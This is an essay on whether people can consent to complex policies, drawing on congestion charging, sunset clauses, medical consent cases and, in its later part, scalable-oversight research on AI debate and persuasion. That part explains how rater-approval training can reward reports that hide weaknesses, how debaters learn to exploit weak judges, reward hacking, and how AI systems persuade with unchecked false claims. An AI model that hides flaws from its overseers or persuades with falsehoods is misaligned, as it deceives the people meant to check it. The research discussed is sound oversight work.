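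A trial can also miss effects that nobody thinks to measure or that depend on later events. Stockholm's evaluation produced almost 30 reports, on subjects from shops to taxis, but it could not cover a 2008 court decision that company-car drivers owe no extra tax when their employer pays the congestion charge. When the city raised the peak charge by 75% in 2016, private cars crossing at peak times fell by 12%, while company cars rose by 4%. Three quarters of company-car drivers belong to the top three of eleven income classes, so the charge had become a good deal easier on the well-off than the one people voted for.

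### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to run a region's electricity grid more cheaply, but with a 1% chance each year of a blackout lasting weeks. A one-year trial has a 99% chance of ending without such a blackout. Voters see lower bills and approve the plan. Over the next thirty years, the chance of at least one such blackout is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

More trials help, but slowly. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, then *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often use the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of *p* at which *n* trials without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

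| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers, so the first two rows use the exact formula. One year without a blackout rules out almost no level of risk. The region would need about 300 such years to show that the yearly risk of a blackout is below 1%.

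It could get them faster by running the system in 300 towns for one year. That works for faults that occur separately in each town, such as a badly installed switch. But if every town runs the same software, and it fails only in a winter storm that comes once in fifty years, 300 towns in a mild year amount to little more than one trial. Engineers can simulate the storm instead, but then voters must again trust a model.

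### Laws that lapse

A legislature can also approve a policy for a limited time. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas withdrawing a central bank's mandate takes a new law. Experimental legislation allows a different rule in certain places or for a certain period, and usually requires an evaluation of the results.

In practice, legislatures often renew temporary laws. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, in which sixteen surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. Parliament brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure and still has to renew it every year. Some laws do end on schedule, such as the American ban on assault weapons, which expired in 2004, ten years after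 Congress passed it. These well-known cases do not show how often temporary laws are renewed overall, but they show that an expiry date guarantees only another vote, in which legislators may renew the law.

Renewing a law that works can be the right decision, but it is a poor sign when legislators renew one without looking at the evidence. In 2007 France began testing a new income supplement for low-paid workers in some departments. Parliament extended it nationwide in December 2008, before the evaluators delivered their final report.

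By the time a law comes up for renewal, people have also adapted to it, and letting it lapse may be worse than never having passed it. This gives more power to whoever writes the renewal bill, much as the threat of closed schools gave more power to Oregon's school boards. New York's transit agency has tied $15 billion of projects to the toll, and more than $6 billion of that work was under construction by January 2026. A sunset clause on the toll would now risk leaving subway stations unfinished.

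Stockholm avoided most of this. The city published a target before the trial, switched the charge off before the vote, and spent none of the future income from the charge until voters had approved it. A No vote would have wasted the money already spent on the cameras, which were part of a system that cost about 200 million euros, but drivers would have kept the charge-free streets they already had in August. Parliament could follow the same order with the pension contributions. It would first write down how many lost jobs would count as failure, then return to the old rate after two years, and then hold the vote.

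## Medical consent without full understanding

Patients must decide whether to have an operation without trying it first, whereas Stockholm's drivers experienced the congestion charge before they voted on it. Patients usually cannot check the surgeon's reasoning either. Doctors still need their permission, and courts have had to decide how much a patient must know for that permission to be valid.

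### The risk that Nadine Montgomery did not hear about

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She has diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with heavy shoulders, and she is just over five feet tall. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick in the pelvis during birth. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she did not ask about specific risks, and McLellan told her she could deliver vaginally.

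The baby's shoulders got stuck. He did not get enough oxygen in the twelve minutes before McLellan freed him, and he has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both.

McLellan said that grave injuries to the baby were very rare. She also believed that nearly all diabetic women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts accepted her silence because other responsible doctors would have kept quiet too.

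In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court held that estimating a treatment's risks takes medical skill but deciding whether to tell the patient about them does not, because she may have non-medical reasons for her choice (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to ensure that patients know of any material risk and any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

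Whether a risk is material cannot be decided by its probability alone. The judges cite an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the other.

Doctors must also make themselves understood. Kerr and Reed add that neither "bombarding the patient with technical information" nor collecting a signature fulfils this duty. A patient may say that she would rather not know. A doctor may withhold information about a risk if hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to stop her from making a choice the doctor dislikes.

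Montgomery has a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister are doctors, so she could have followed an explanation. The problem was that information was withheld from her, as it was from the defendants whom COMPAS scored, not that she couldn't understand it. Her case has more to do with who decides which options are offered. McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but for a date five days before the planned birth. She ignored the scan's 10% margin of error because allowing for it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic mothers. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. Montgomery was not offered a caesarean because of a threshold and an estimate that she never saw, much as the pension system might exclude 250 packages because of a limit on contributions.

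Lady Hale, who agreed with the other judges, suspected that McLellan's view of caesareans rested partly on a belief that natural birth was morally better. She could infer this because McLellan explained her reasoning in court. A duty to disclose covers only risks that someone has found, and McLellan knew the 9 to 10% figure. She also admitted that disclosing it would have changed the decision, so judges could rule on her failure to do so without being obstetricians.

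### How much people understand when they consent

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five accepted parts of informed consent. The researcher or doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them and see how they apply to her. She must also have the capacity to decide, and she must decide voluntarily, without coercion. The fifth part is the decision itself, which many writers call authorisation.

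A vote for the pension bill authorises it, and the ministry can satisfy disclosure by publishing everything, but the voters lack understanding. If the fund will stop paying pensions in January unless the bill passes, it is also doubtful how voluntary the vote is.

In medicine, too, people often consent without fully understanding what they are agreeing to. Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies that had questioned clinical trial participants, or their parents or guardians, about what they had agreed to.

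| What people had to understand | Share who did | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The trial had risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

None of these figures had improved in thirty years. Trials may have become harder to explain, or researchers may not have tried hard enough. The data may also have been too limited to show an improvement.

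The averages combine very different results. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge with questionnaires. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. In an Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Some researchers asked their questions months or years after patients had signed, so some patients had probably forgotten what they once understood. But people did worse on several points when they had to answer in their own words, which suggests that multiple-choice questions overstate understanding.

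Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that present practice is ethically questionable. That follows if consent requires people to understand everything they agree to.

### Consent as a limited waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that fully informed consent is unattainable and unnecessary. People have protections by default, such as the right not to have strangers cut or drug them. Consent waives particular protections for a particular purpose and leaves the others in place. A woman who agrees to a caesarean lets the surgeon cut her open to deliver the baby, but she does not let the surgeon take a kidney or operate while drunk. She has to know what she is waiving, and nobody may deceive her about it, but she does not have to know how the anaesthetic works.

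This is a better account of what patients do, and it explains why their consent is not a sham. But some of the trial figures are bad by this standard too. Patients can normally expect a doctor to choose the treatment that seems best for them. People who join a randomised trial give that up, and about half of them did not understand this. A quarter did not know they could leave the trial, although the right to leave was the most useful protection they still had.

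The pension vote can meet the waiver account's standard more easily than a demand for full understanding. Members can list what the bill takes from people, such as two years of retirement or part of their wages, without following the modelling. In surgery, however, consent also depends heavily on the protections that the patient keeps, and these have value because other surgeons can tell whether the team respected them. If no actuary can follow the pension model, nobody can tell whether the system kept to the purpose that parliament approved.

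### Research on people whom nobody can ask

American rules allow some research without individual consent. An unconscious car-crash victim cannot consent, and an experimental treatment may work only if paramedics give it within minutes. The federal regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR) lets a review board, which is an ethics committee, approve a trial without consent only if the patients' lives are in danger and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must also be one that might benefit the patients themselves and that could not practicably be run with consent.

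The rule then requires public safeguards in place of the missing consent. Researchers must consult representatives of the community, announce the plan and its risks beforehand, and publish the results. An independent committee must monitor the data. Researchers must also try to reach a relative while there is still time for the relative to object. Afterwards, someone must tell the patient or family what happened and that the patient may leave the trial.

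This is the closest thing in medicine to public consent, because a community hears about a plan and a board approves it for people who cannot evaluate it. The most widely publicised of the early trials tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin by Northfield Laboratories. Ambulances do not carry blood, which has a short shelf life, so paramedics give bleeding patients saline, which replaces fluid but carries no oxygen. The trial randomly assigned patients to get saline or PolyHeme in the ambulance. At the hospital, the saline group could have blood immediately, while the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units over twelve hours, before getting any blood.

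The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the hospital stage in an open letter, which Senator Grassley (2006) sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They supported the rule and did not object to the ambulance stage. But hospitals have blood, which is a good treatment for blood loss, so the condition for skipping consent no longer held there. Hospital staff tried to get consent, but a patient who gave no answer stayed in the trial.

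The scientific case for the hospital stage was that transfusions have risks and nobody knew whether PolyHeme or blood was better. The critics accepted this as a reason for a trial with consent. They also thought the twelve hours imitated battlefield conditions, where evacuation can be slow, which would mean that civilians bore the risk for the benefit of soldiers. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore et al., 2009), the trial's own report, gives the median journey to hospital as 26 minutes.

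Kipnis, King and Nelson found this fault by comparing the trial's design with the rule, so they did not need to know whether PolyHeme worked. Several review boards had spotted the same problem and withheld approval, but boards in 18 states approved the trial. Under the rule, a board that withholds approval must give its reasons in writing, and the company must pass those reasons to the FDA and to other boards considering the trial. The critics could not confirm that this had happened.

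Moore and colleagues report that 13.4% of the PolyHeme group died within thirty days, against 9.6% of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not quite support the company's view, reported in Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients*, that the outcomes were similar. With 350 patients in one group and 364 in the other, a rough 95% interval runs from about one percentage point fewer deaths with PolyHeme to over eight points more. The FDA refused to approve the product in May 2009, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy, according to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023).

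By then Natanson, Kern and colleagues had pooled 16 trials of five blood substitutes in *Cell-free hemoglobin-based blood substitutes and risk of myocardial infarction and death* (2008). Patients who received a substitute were 1.3 times as likely to die as the controls and 2.7 times as likely to have a heart attack. The trade press article *FDA said to have ignored blood substitute dangers* reports their complaint that neither the public nor the review boards could see the safety data from earlier trials. If they are right, the boards and communities approved PolyHeme without the most important facts about it.

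### What the public part achieved

Few people knew about the trial. The organisers offered a bracelet reading "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study", but CBS News' *Substitute Blood, Without Consent* reported early in the trial that only a handful of people had asked for one. At a health fair in Berwyn, Illinois, 57 residents heard a presentation and one objected on the response form. A critic of the trial writes in Bioethics Today's *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release* that a telephone survey of more than ten thousand people around Albany, New York, found almost nobody who had heard of it.

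The announcements can matter little to patients and their relatives, as a later trial that gave plasma to bleeding patients in air ambulances shows. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) interviewed 93 patients and relatives for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*. None had learned of the trial from the public announcements or known that they could opt out. Yet 90.3% were glad that they or their relative had taken part, and only 8.6% would have opted out if they had known how.

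This result is good for the researchers, but the survey came after plasma had saved lives. A quarter of the Pittsburgh patients had died before it took place, and only nine of the interviews were with relatives of patients who had died. When the interviewer asked people to imagine that plasma had made no difference or done harm, the share who accepted enrolment without consent in their own case fell from 88.2% to 79.6%. Approval after the fact depends partly on whether the treatment happened to work, and it cannot replace permission beforehand.

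The review board makes the decision, so consultation does not give a community a veto. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of public attitudes, notes that regulators never clearly defined what consultation is for. Consultation probably works best as a way to find objections that researchers have missed.

The strict conditions on emergency research are the most worth copying. Researchers may skip consent only when there is no time to ask and no satisfactory treatment to offer instead. A government with fifteen years before its pension fund runs out of money has time to ask its citizens, and it should not gain an emergency exception by delaying until no time is left.

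### Where the patient and the citizen part

A patient can refuse treatment without anyone else's agreement. If Montgomery had asked for a caesarean, she would have had one, whatever other mothers chose. But if 55 members of a 100-member parliament vote for the pension bill, the people whom the other 45 represent will also work until 68.

Majority rule is justified because everyone has an equal vote and the losers can try to win next time, but those who voted No have still not consented. The medical standard can therefore help to settle what voters should be told before they decide, but it cannot explain why the outcome binds those who lost. A bill could sometimes let them opt out, for example by allowing manual workers to retire at 66 on a smaller pension. However, if the nine changes work only when everybody takes part, such opt-outs might make the plan fail.

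Patients can also ask a second doctor, who has no pride at stake in the first diagnosis. This check is weakening as AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosing some cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where they had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

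Suppose a patient with a very hard case gets one diagnosis from the system and a different one from her doctor. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, the chance that the system is right and the doctor wrong is 0.83 × 0.64, or 53%. The chance of the reverse is 0.17 × 0.36, or 6%, and the chance that both are wrong is 11%. When they disagree, then, the system is right about 76% of the time and the doctor about 9%. The doctor's objection lowers the patient's confidence in the system only from 83% to 76%, so she should usually still follow it.

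The patient has some recourse because her doctor can order a biopsy that would show whether the system is wrong. Members of parliament have no comparable test for a forecast about 2060. An economist who disagrees with the pension model may be in the same position as the doctor with the 9% chance, but nobody has the scores that would show it.

Doctors also owe patients a duty of care and can be sued for harm, as when Montgomery sought damages on her son's behalf. Legislators can lose their seats, but most of those who vote on the pension bill will have retired before its results are known. It would be easier to hold a minister responsible for what legislators were told, as the court held McLellan responsible for what she told Montgomery. A judge who could not assess the model could still find that the ministry had hidden a known risk or a cheaper plan.

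Some critics think AI-derived decisions should not be binding. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine systems that gather people's opinions and combine them into a statement of what the group wants. They think such statements can guide a public debate but should not settle it. They also want designers to explain their design choices so that people can assess them and, where relevant, consent to them. This position could be extended to argue that decisions by such systems lack informed consent, because people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand.

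That is too strong as a general claim, because patients commit themselves to anaesthetics that they could not begin to explain. They do have to understand what they are committing to, and members who know that the bill means working until 68 have understood an important part of it. The argument is much stronger against a system that infers what people want and binds them without a vote, because those people have not committed themselves to anything. McLellan correctly predicted what her patients would choose, and treated the prediction as a reason not to ask them.

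### A consent form for a policy

If a ministry owed voters the same duty a doctor owes a patient, it would have to give them something like this before the vote on the pension bill.

| What the form would have to state | In the case of the pension bill |
|---|---|
| What people give up | Two years of retirement, higher contributions, the fund's forests |
| Material risks for each group | Roofers may be too worn out to work until 68 |
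| Reasonable alternatives | The best rejected plan for each group that loses |
| What happens after a No | How long the fund can pay under the present law, according to the state's auditors |
| What nobody knows | Why the nine changes work together, and whether they will |
| Who prepared the options | The ministry's instructions to the AI system, its developer, every known limit on the search |
| How to undo it | The date after which each change becomes too costly to reverse |
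| Who answers for harm | A named minister, and any compensation for people whom the plan fails |

A government would find the row on what nobody knows the hardest to write. Surgeons can usually quantify a risk because they have done the operation before, but the ministry has never carried out a reform quite like this one.

The form would also have to be short. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) describe current consent forms for medical research as long, legalistic and too hard for many of the people who sign them in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. Tam and colleagues mention evidence that clearer forms and longer conversations improve understanding, but multimedia presentations do not. The ministry could test a draft on a few hundred voters and ask them to explain in their own words what they would lose. If half could not name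 one thing, as happens with the risks of clinical trials, the ministry should rewrite the form.

Patients may tell a doctor to skip the list of risks because the risks are their own, but members of parliament should not have that option, since most of the risks they accept will fall on other people.

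## Experiments in supervising an AI that knows more than its judge

Companies train AI models partly by having people rate the models' answers, but increasingly the questions are hard enough that the raters may not know which answer is right. Researchers on scalable oversight have tested several ways of helping such raters. The judges in their experiments were in much the same position as members of parliament voting on the pension bill, although the researchers did not have parliaments in mind.

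### What approval rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models, people compare answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This process measures only whether a rater would think an answer is correct, not whether it is.

Suppose a model writes a report on a pension plan that has a serious weakness. If the report mentions the weakness, raters approve it 60% of the time. If the report omits it, raters who notice the omission always reject the report, but raters who miss it approve 90% of the time. When raters notice with probability *c*, they approve the report 0.9 × (1 − *c*) of the time, which is more than 60% whenever *c* is below one third. Training would then favour omitting the weakness, even if the model intends no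 deception, because training reinforces whatever raters approve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training of this kind rewarded misleading answers that looked fine on the surface.

A single vote in parliament doesn't train an AI system, but a ministry that wants its bills to pass will keep using a system whose bills pass and change the instructions after a defeat. Over several years, this selects for convincing bills much as training would. The ministry could also select for them in an afternoon by having the system draft fifty versions and predict which one members would accept. Members with three weeks to read several thousand pages probably notice far fewer than a third of the weaknesses.

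Imperfect help can still be useful to a judge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

### Critics and smaller questions

An AI system can criticise another system's work, or its own, and leave a person to check each criticism. Checking a named weakness usually takes much less time than finding it. If a critic raised *c* from 20% to 50% in the example above, approval of the report that hides the weakness would fall from 72% to 45%, and admitting the weakness would become the better strategy.

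Critics can also learn to please the judge. If raters reward criticisms that sound damaging, training will produce a critic that reports serious faults in good work. A critic trained on the same data as the author may also miss the same mistakes. Judges have faults too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) takes its title from one of them, the tendency to accept whatever fits what one already believes.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes another method, called "factored cognition", which splits a task into parts that a person can manage. One member's assistant could check the number of contributors in the pension model, another the death rates and a third the tax rules, although none of them could follow the whole model. Some researchers want to automate this by training an AI to imitate people's judgments on small questions, then using many copies of it on larger ones.

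The pension bill would be hard to split among checkers, because its nine changes work only as a set. They form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, any of which may contain a fault. If one change raised the retirement age and another tightened the rules for disability benefit, each might look reasonable to the person who checked it. Only someone who saw both would realise that a worn-out roofer of 66 could claim neither pension nor benefit.

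### A debate about one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning.

Suppose system A claims the pension fund will be solvent in 2060, and publishes an analysis with a hundred steps, each of which uses earlier results. An accountant working for parliament needs a day to check one step and has fifteen working days before the vote. If exactly one step is wrong and she picks fifteen at random, she has a 15% chance of finding the error.

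System B reads the same analysis and objects that, in step 63, A multiplied the number of contributors by the average full-time wage, although three in ten contributors work part time. The accountant spends one day checking step 63 and ignores the other 99. She finds that B is right, so A's conclusion does not follow, and A loses. If B's objection had been false, the same check would have shown that, and B would have lost.

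If step 63 is too complicated for the accountant, A has to divide it into ten smaller steps, and B has to say which of those is wrong. After two such divisions, the accountant has only one step to check, even in an analysis with 10,000 small steps. If B cannot name any step that turns out to be faulty, that is fairly good evidence for the analysis, because B is as capable as A and gains only by winning.

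Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Some problems, such as a large sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check once someone presents a solution. These problems belong to the class NP, and they are the only kind a judge can settle by hearing from a single adviser. A claim that White can force a win from a given position in a game like chess is harder to check, because White's plan needs an answer to every possible reply and nobody could read the full list. But if two perfect players play on from that position, the judge only has to follow one game and see who wins. Similarly, a judge with limited time could use perfect debaters to settle any problem in the wider class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long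 it takes.

The paper also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that tried to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the second assumption for the simpler case of a person who questions one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a false claim passes a check that the person does properly, and how often the person does a check badly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But the person's mistakes could also make a true claim fail at least one of the three checks 27% of the time.

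### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the example, B could say which step was wrong. Sometimes, though, a debater knows that an argument must contain a mistake but has no practical way to find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Testing whether a number is prime gives a clear example. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding its divisors may be far beyond any computer. Suppose A claims that such a number is prime. It splits the possible divisors into a hundred ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If B has to name one, it will probably name a range that contains no divisor, and the judge will rule for A. Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but no such test exists for a pension forecast.

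*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by changing B's task. A, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, but B, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. A can then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim. If A cannot find the flaw either, it cannot pick out a claim that B has badly misjudged, so it gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

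Suppose B gives each of the hundred pension steps a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is only 37%, so the judge learns that the conclusion is shaky even though nobody has found a mistake. But if the true figure for each step is 99.9%, the chance is 90%, and hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9%. The guarantee therefore applies only to arguments whose conclusions do not change so much when the estimates change slightly. A forecast that five separate methods support would qualify more easily than a chain of a hundred steps that fails if any one step is wrong.

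Debate also fails if the judge cannot check even a single step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that people may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too complex for them to understand. It proposes that the two systems instead work together to resolve their disagreement, using methods from human mediation. This would save the judge much work, but a parliament might then receive an agreed statement that is wrong and that no system has reason to dispute.

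### What happened when people judged debates

In the best-known early experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue over questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. Debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations. The judges lacked access to the text more than the ability to understand it, much like the defendants who could not examine COMPAS.

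*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments since then. In experiments where the judge had all the text the debaters had, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when answering alone.

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges through Prolific, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views, and gave them claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Judges gave their opinion before and after a session of about eleven minutes. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

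| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups equally, which is encouraging for public arguments in which each side is suspicious of the other's experts. The single adviser produced large changes in both directions, which its average does not show. It won 74.7% of the time when it argued for the right answer against a judge who had started out wrong, and 50.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer against a judge who had started out right. A government that consults one AI system depends on that system being right, because its judges will follow it quite often when it is wrong.

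Judges also became too sure of themselves. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so in the second case they would have scored better by always answering 50%.

The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate particular people were 78.5% accurate after debates, more accurate than the people they imitated.

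Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 507 human judges and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The five experimental conditions averaged only about a hundred judges each, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance.

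Even a small improvement like this could matter a great deal in a vote. If the 101 members of a parliament judged independently, raising each member's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% would raise the majority's accuracy from about 4% to about 94%. The true gain would be much smaller, because real members hear the same debate and belong to parties, so their judgments are not independent. But the trial found some of this effect. When the researchers combined the judges' answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

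Debate helped AI judges less reliably than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Two smaller open models showed no clear change, and the accuracy of a third, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A parliament that let a cheap model judge debates might therefore do worse than if it had skipped the debate.

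In all these trials, the researchers wrote two options and knew which one was right, and a judge who chose badly lost nothing. A parliament may face two plans that are both bad, cannot look up the answer, and bears the consequences if it chooses badly.

### As the gap widens

Most of these judges faced systems that are now out of date. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how supervision changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They treated supervision as a game between unequal players and gave each player an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. The four games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for security holes that a system had hidden in code, and a game called Wargames.

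*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, at a fixed gap in ability, debate worked best of the four methods, but all four worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

One response is to have people check a modest AI system, which checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. This keeps the gap in ability at each step small, but each step adds a risk of failure. If each step has a 90% chance of catching a system that misbehaves, and supervision fails when any step fails, a chain of five steps works only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps for different conditions.

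Developers have started to use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Carro and colleagues mention another study in which debaters trained before a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

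### Persuasion without an opponent

A ministry's AI system may have no opponent, unlike an AI in a debate, where both sides have equally skilled advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

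Hackenburg and colleagues then limited an AI system to human writing speed and length, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Legislators could therefore easily reduce an AI advocate's advantage by limiting the length of its submissions, but they need someone other than the audience to check its claims.

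True claims are not reliably more persuasive than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But the instruction helps only if whoever runs the system wants accuracy.

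Warning people has had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people beforehand that an AI system would try to persuade them made little difference to how well it talked them out of conspiracy beliefs. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a stronger warning, which disclosed the chatbot's aim and showed people its exact instructions. This warning reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, whereas a simple label had little effect. The subjects differed, so the two studies do not contradict each other. They fit the earlier experiment with mayors' budgets, in which noticing a chatbot's slant gave people little protection. They also suggest that a ministry should publish its system's full instructions instead of just labelling the system.

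A field experiment suggests that most of this research exaggerates the danger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political conversation.

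That is more reassuring about ordinary voters, who rarely discuss tax policy with a chatbot, than about members of parliament, who would open the ministry's system because they wanted to ask about the bill. Their situation is closer to the open conversation. A vote within three weeks also leaves little time for the effect to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a national referendum, a campaign can also reach people who do not seek out a chatbot. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

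### Proofs that a machine can check

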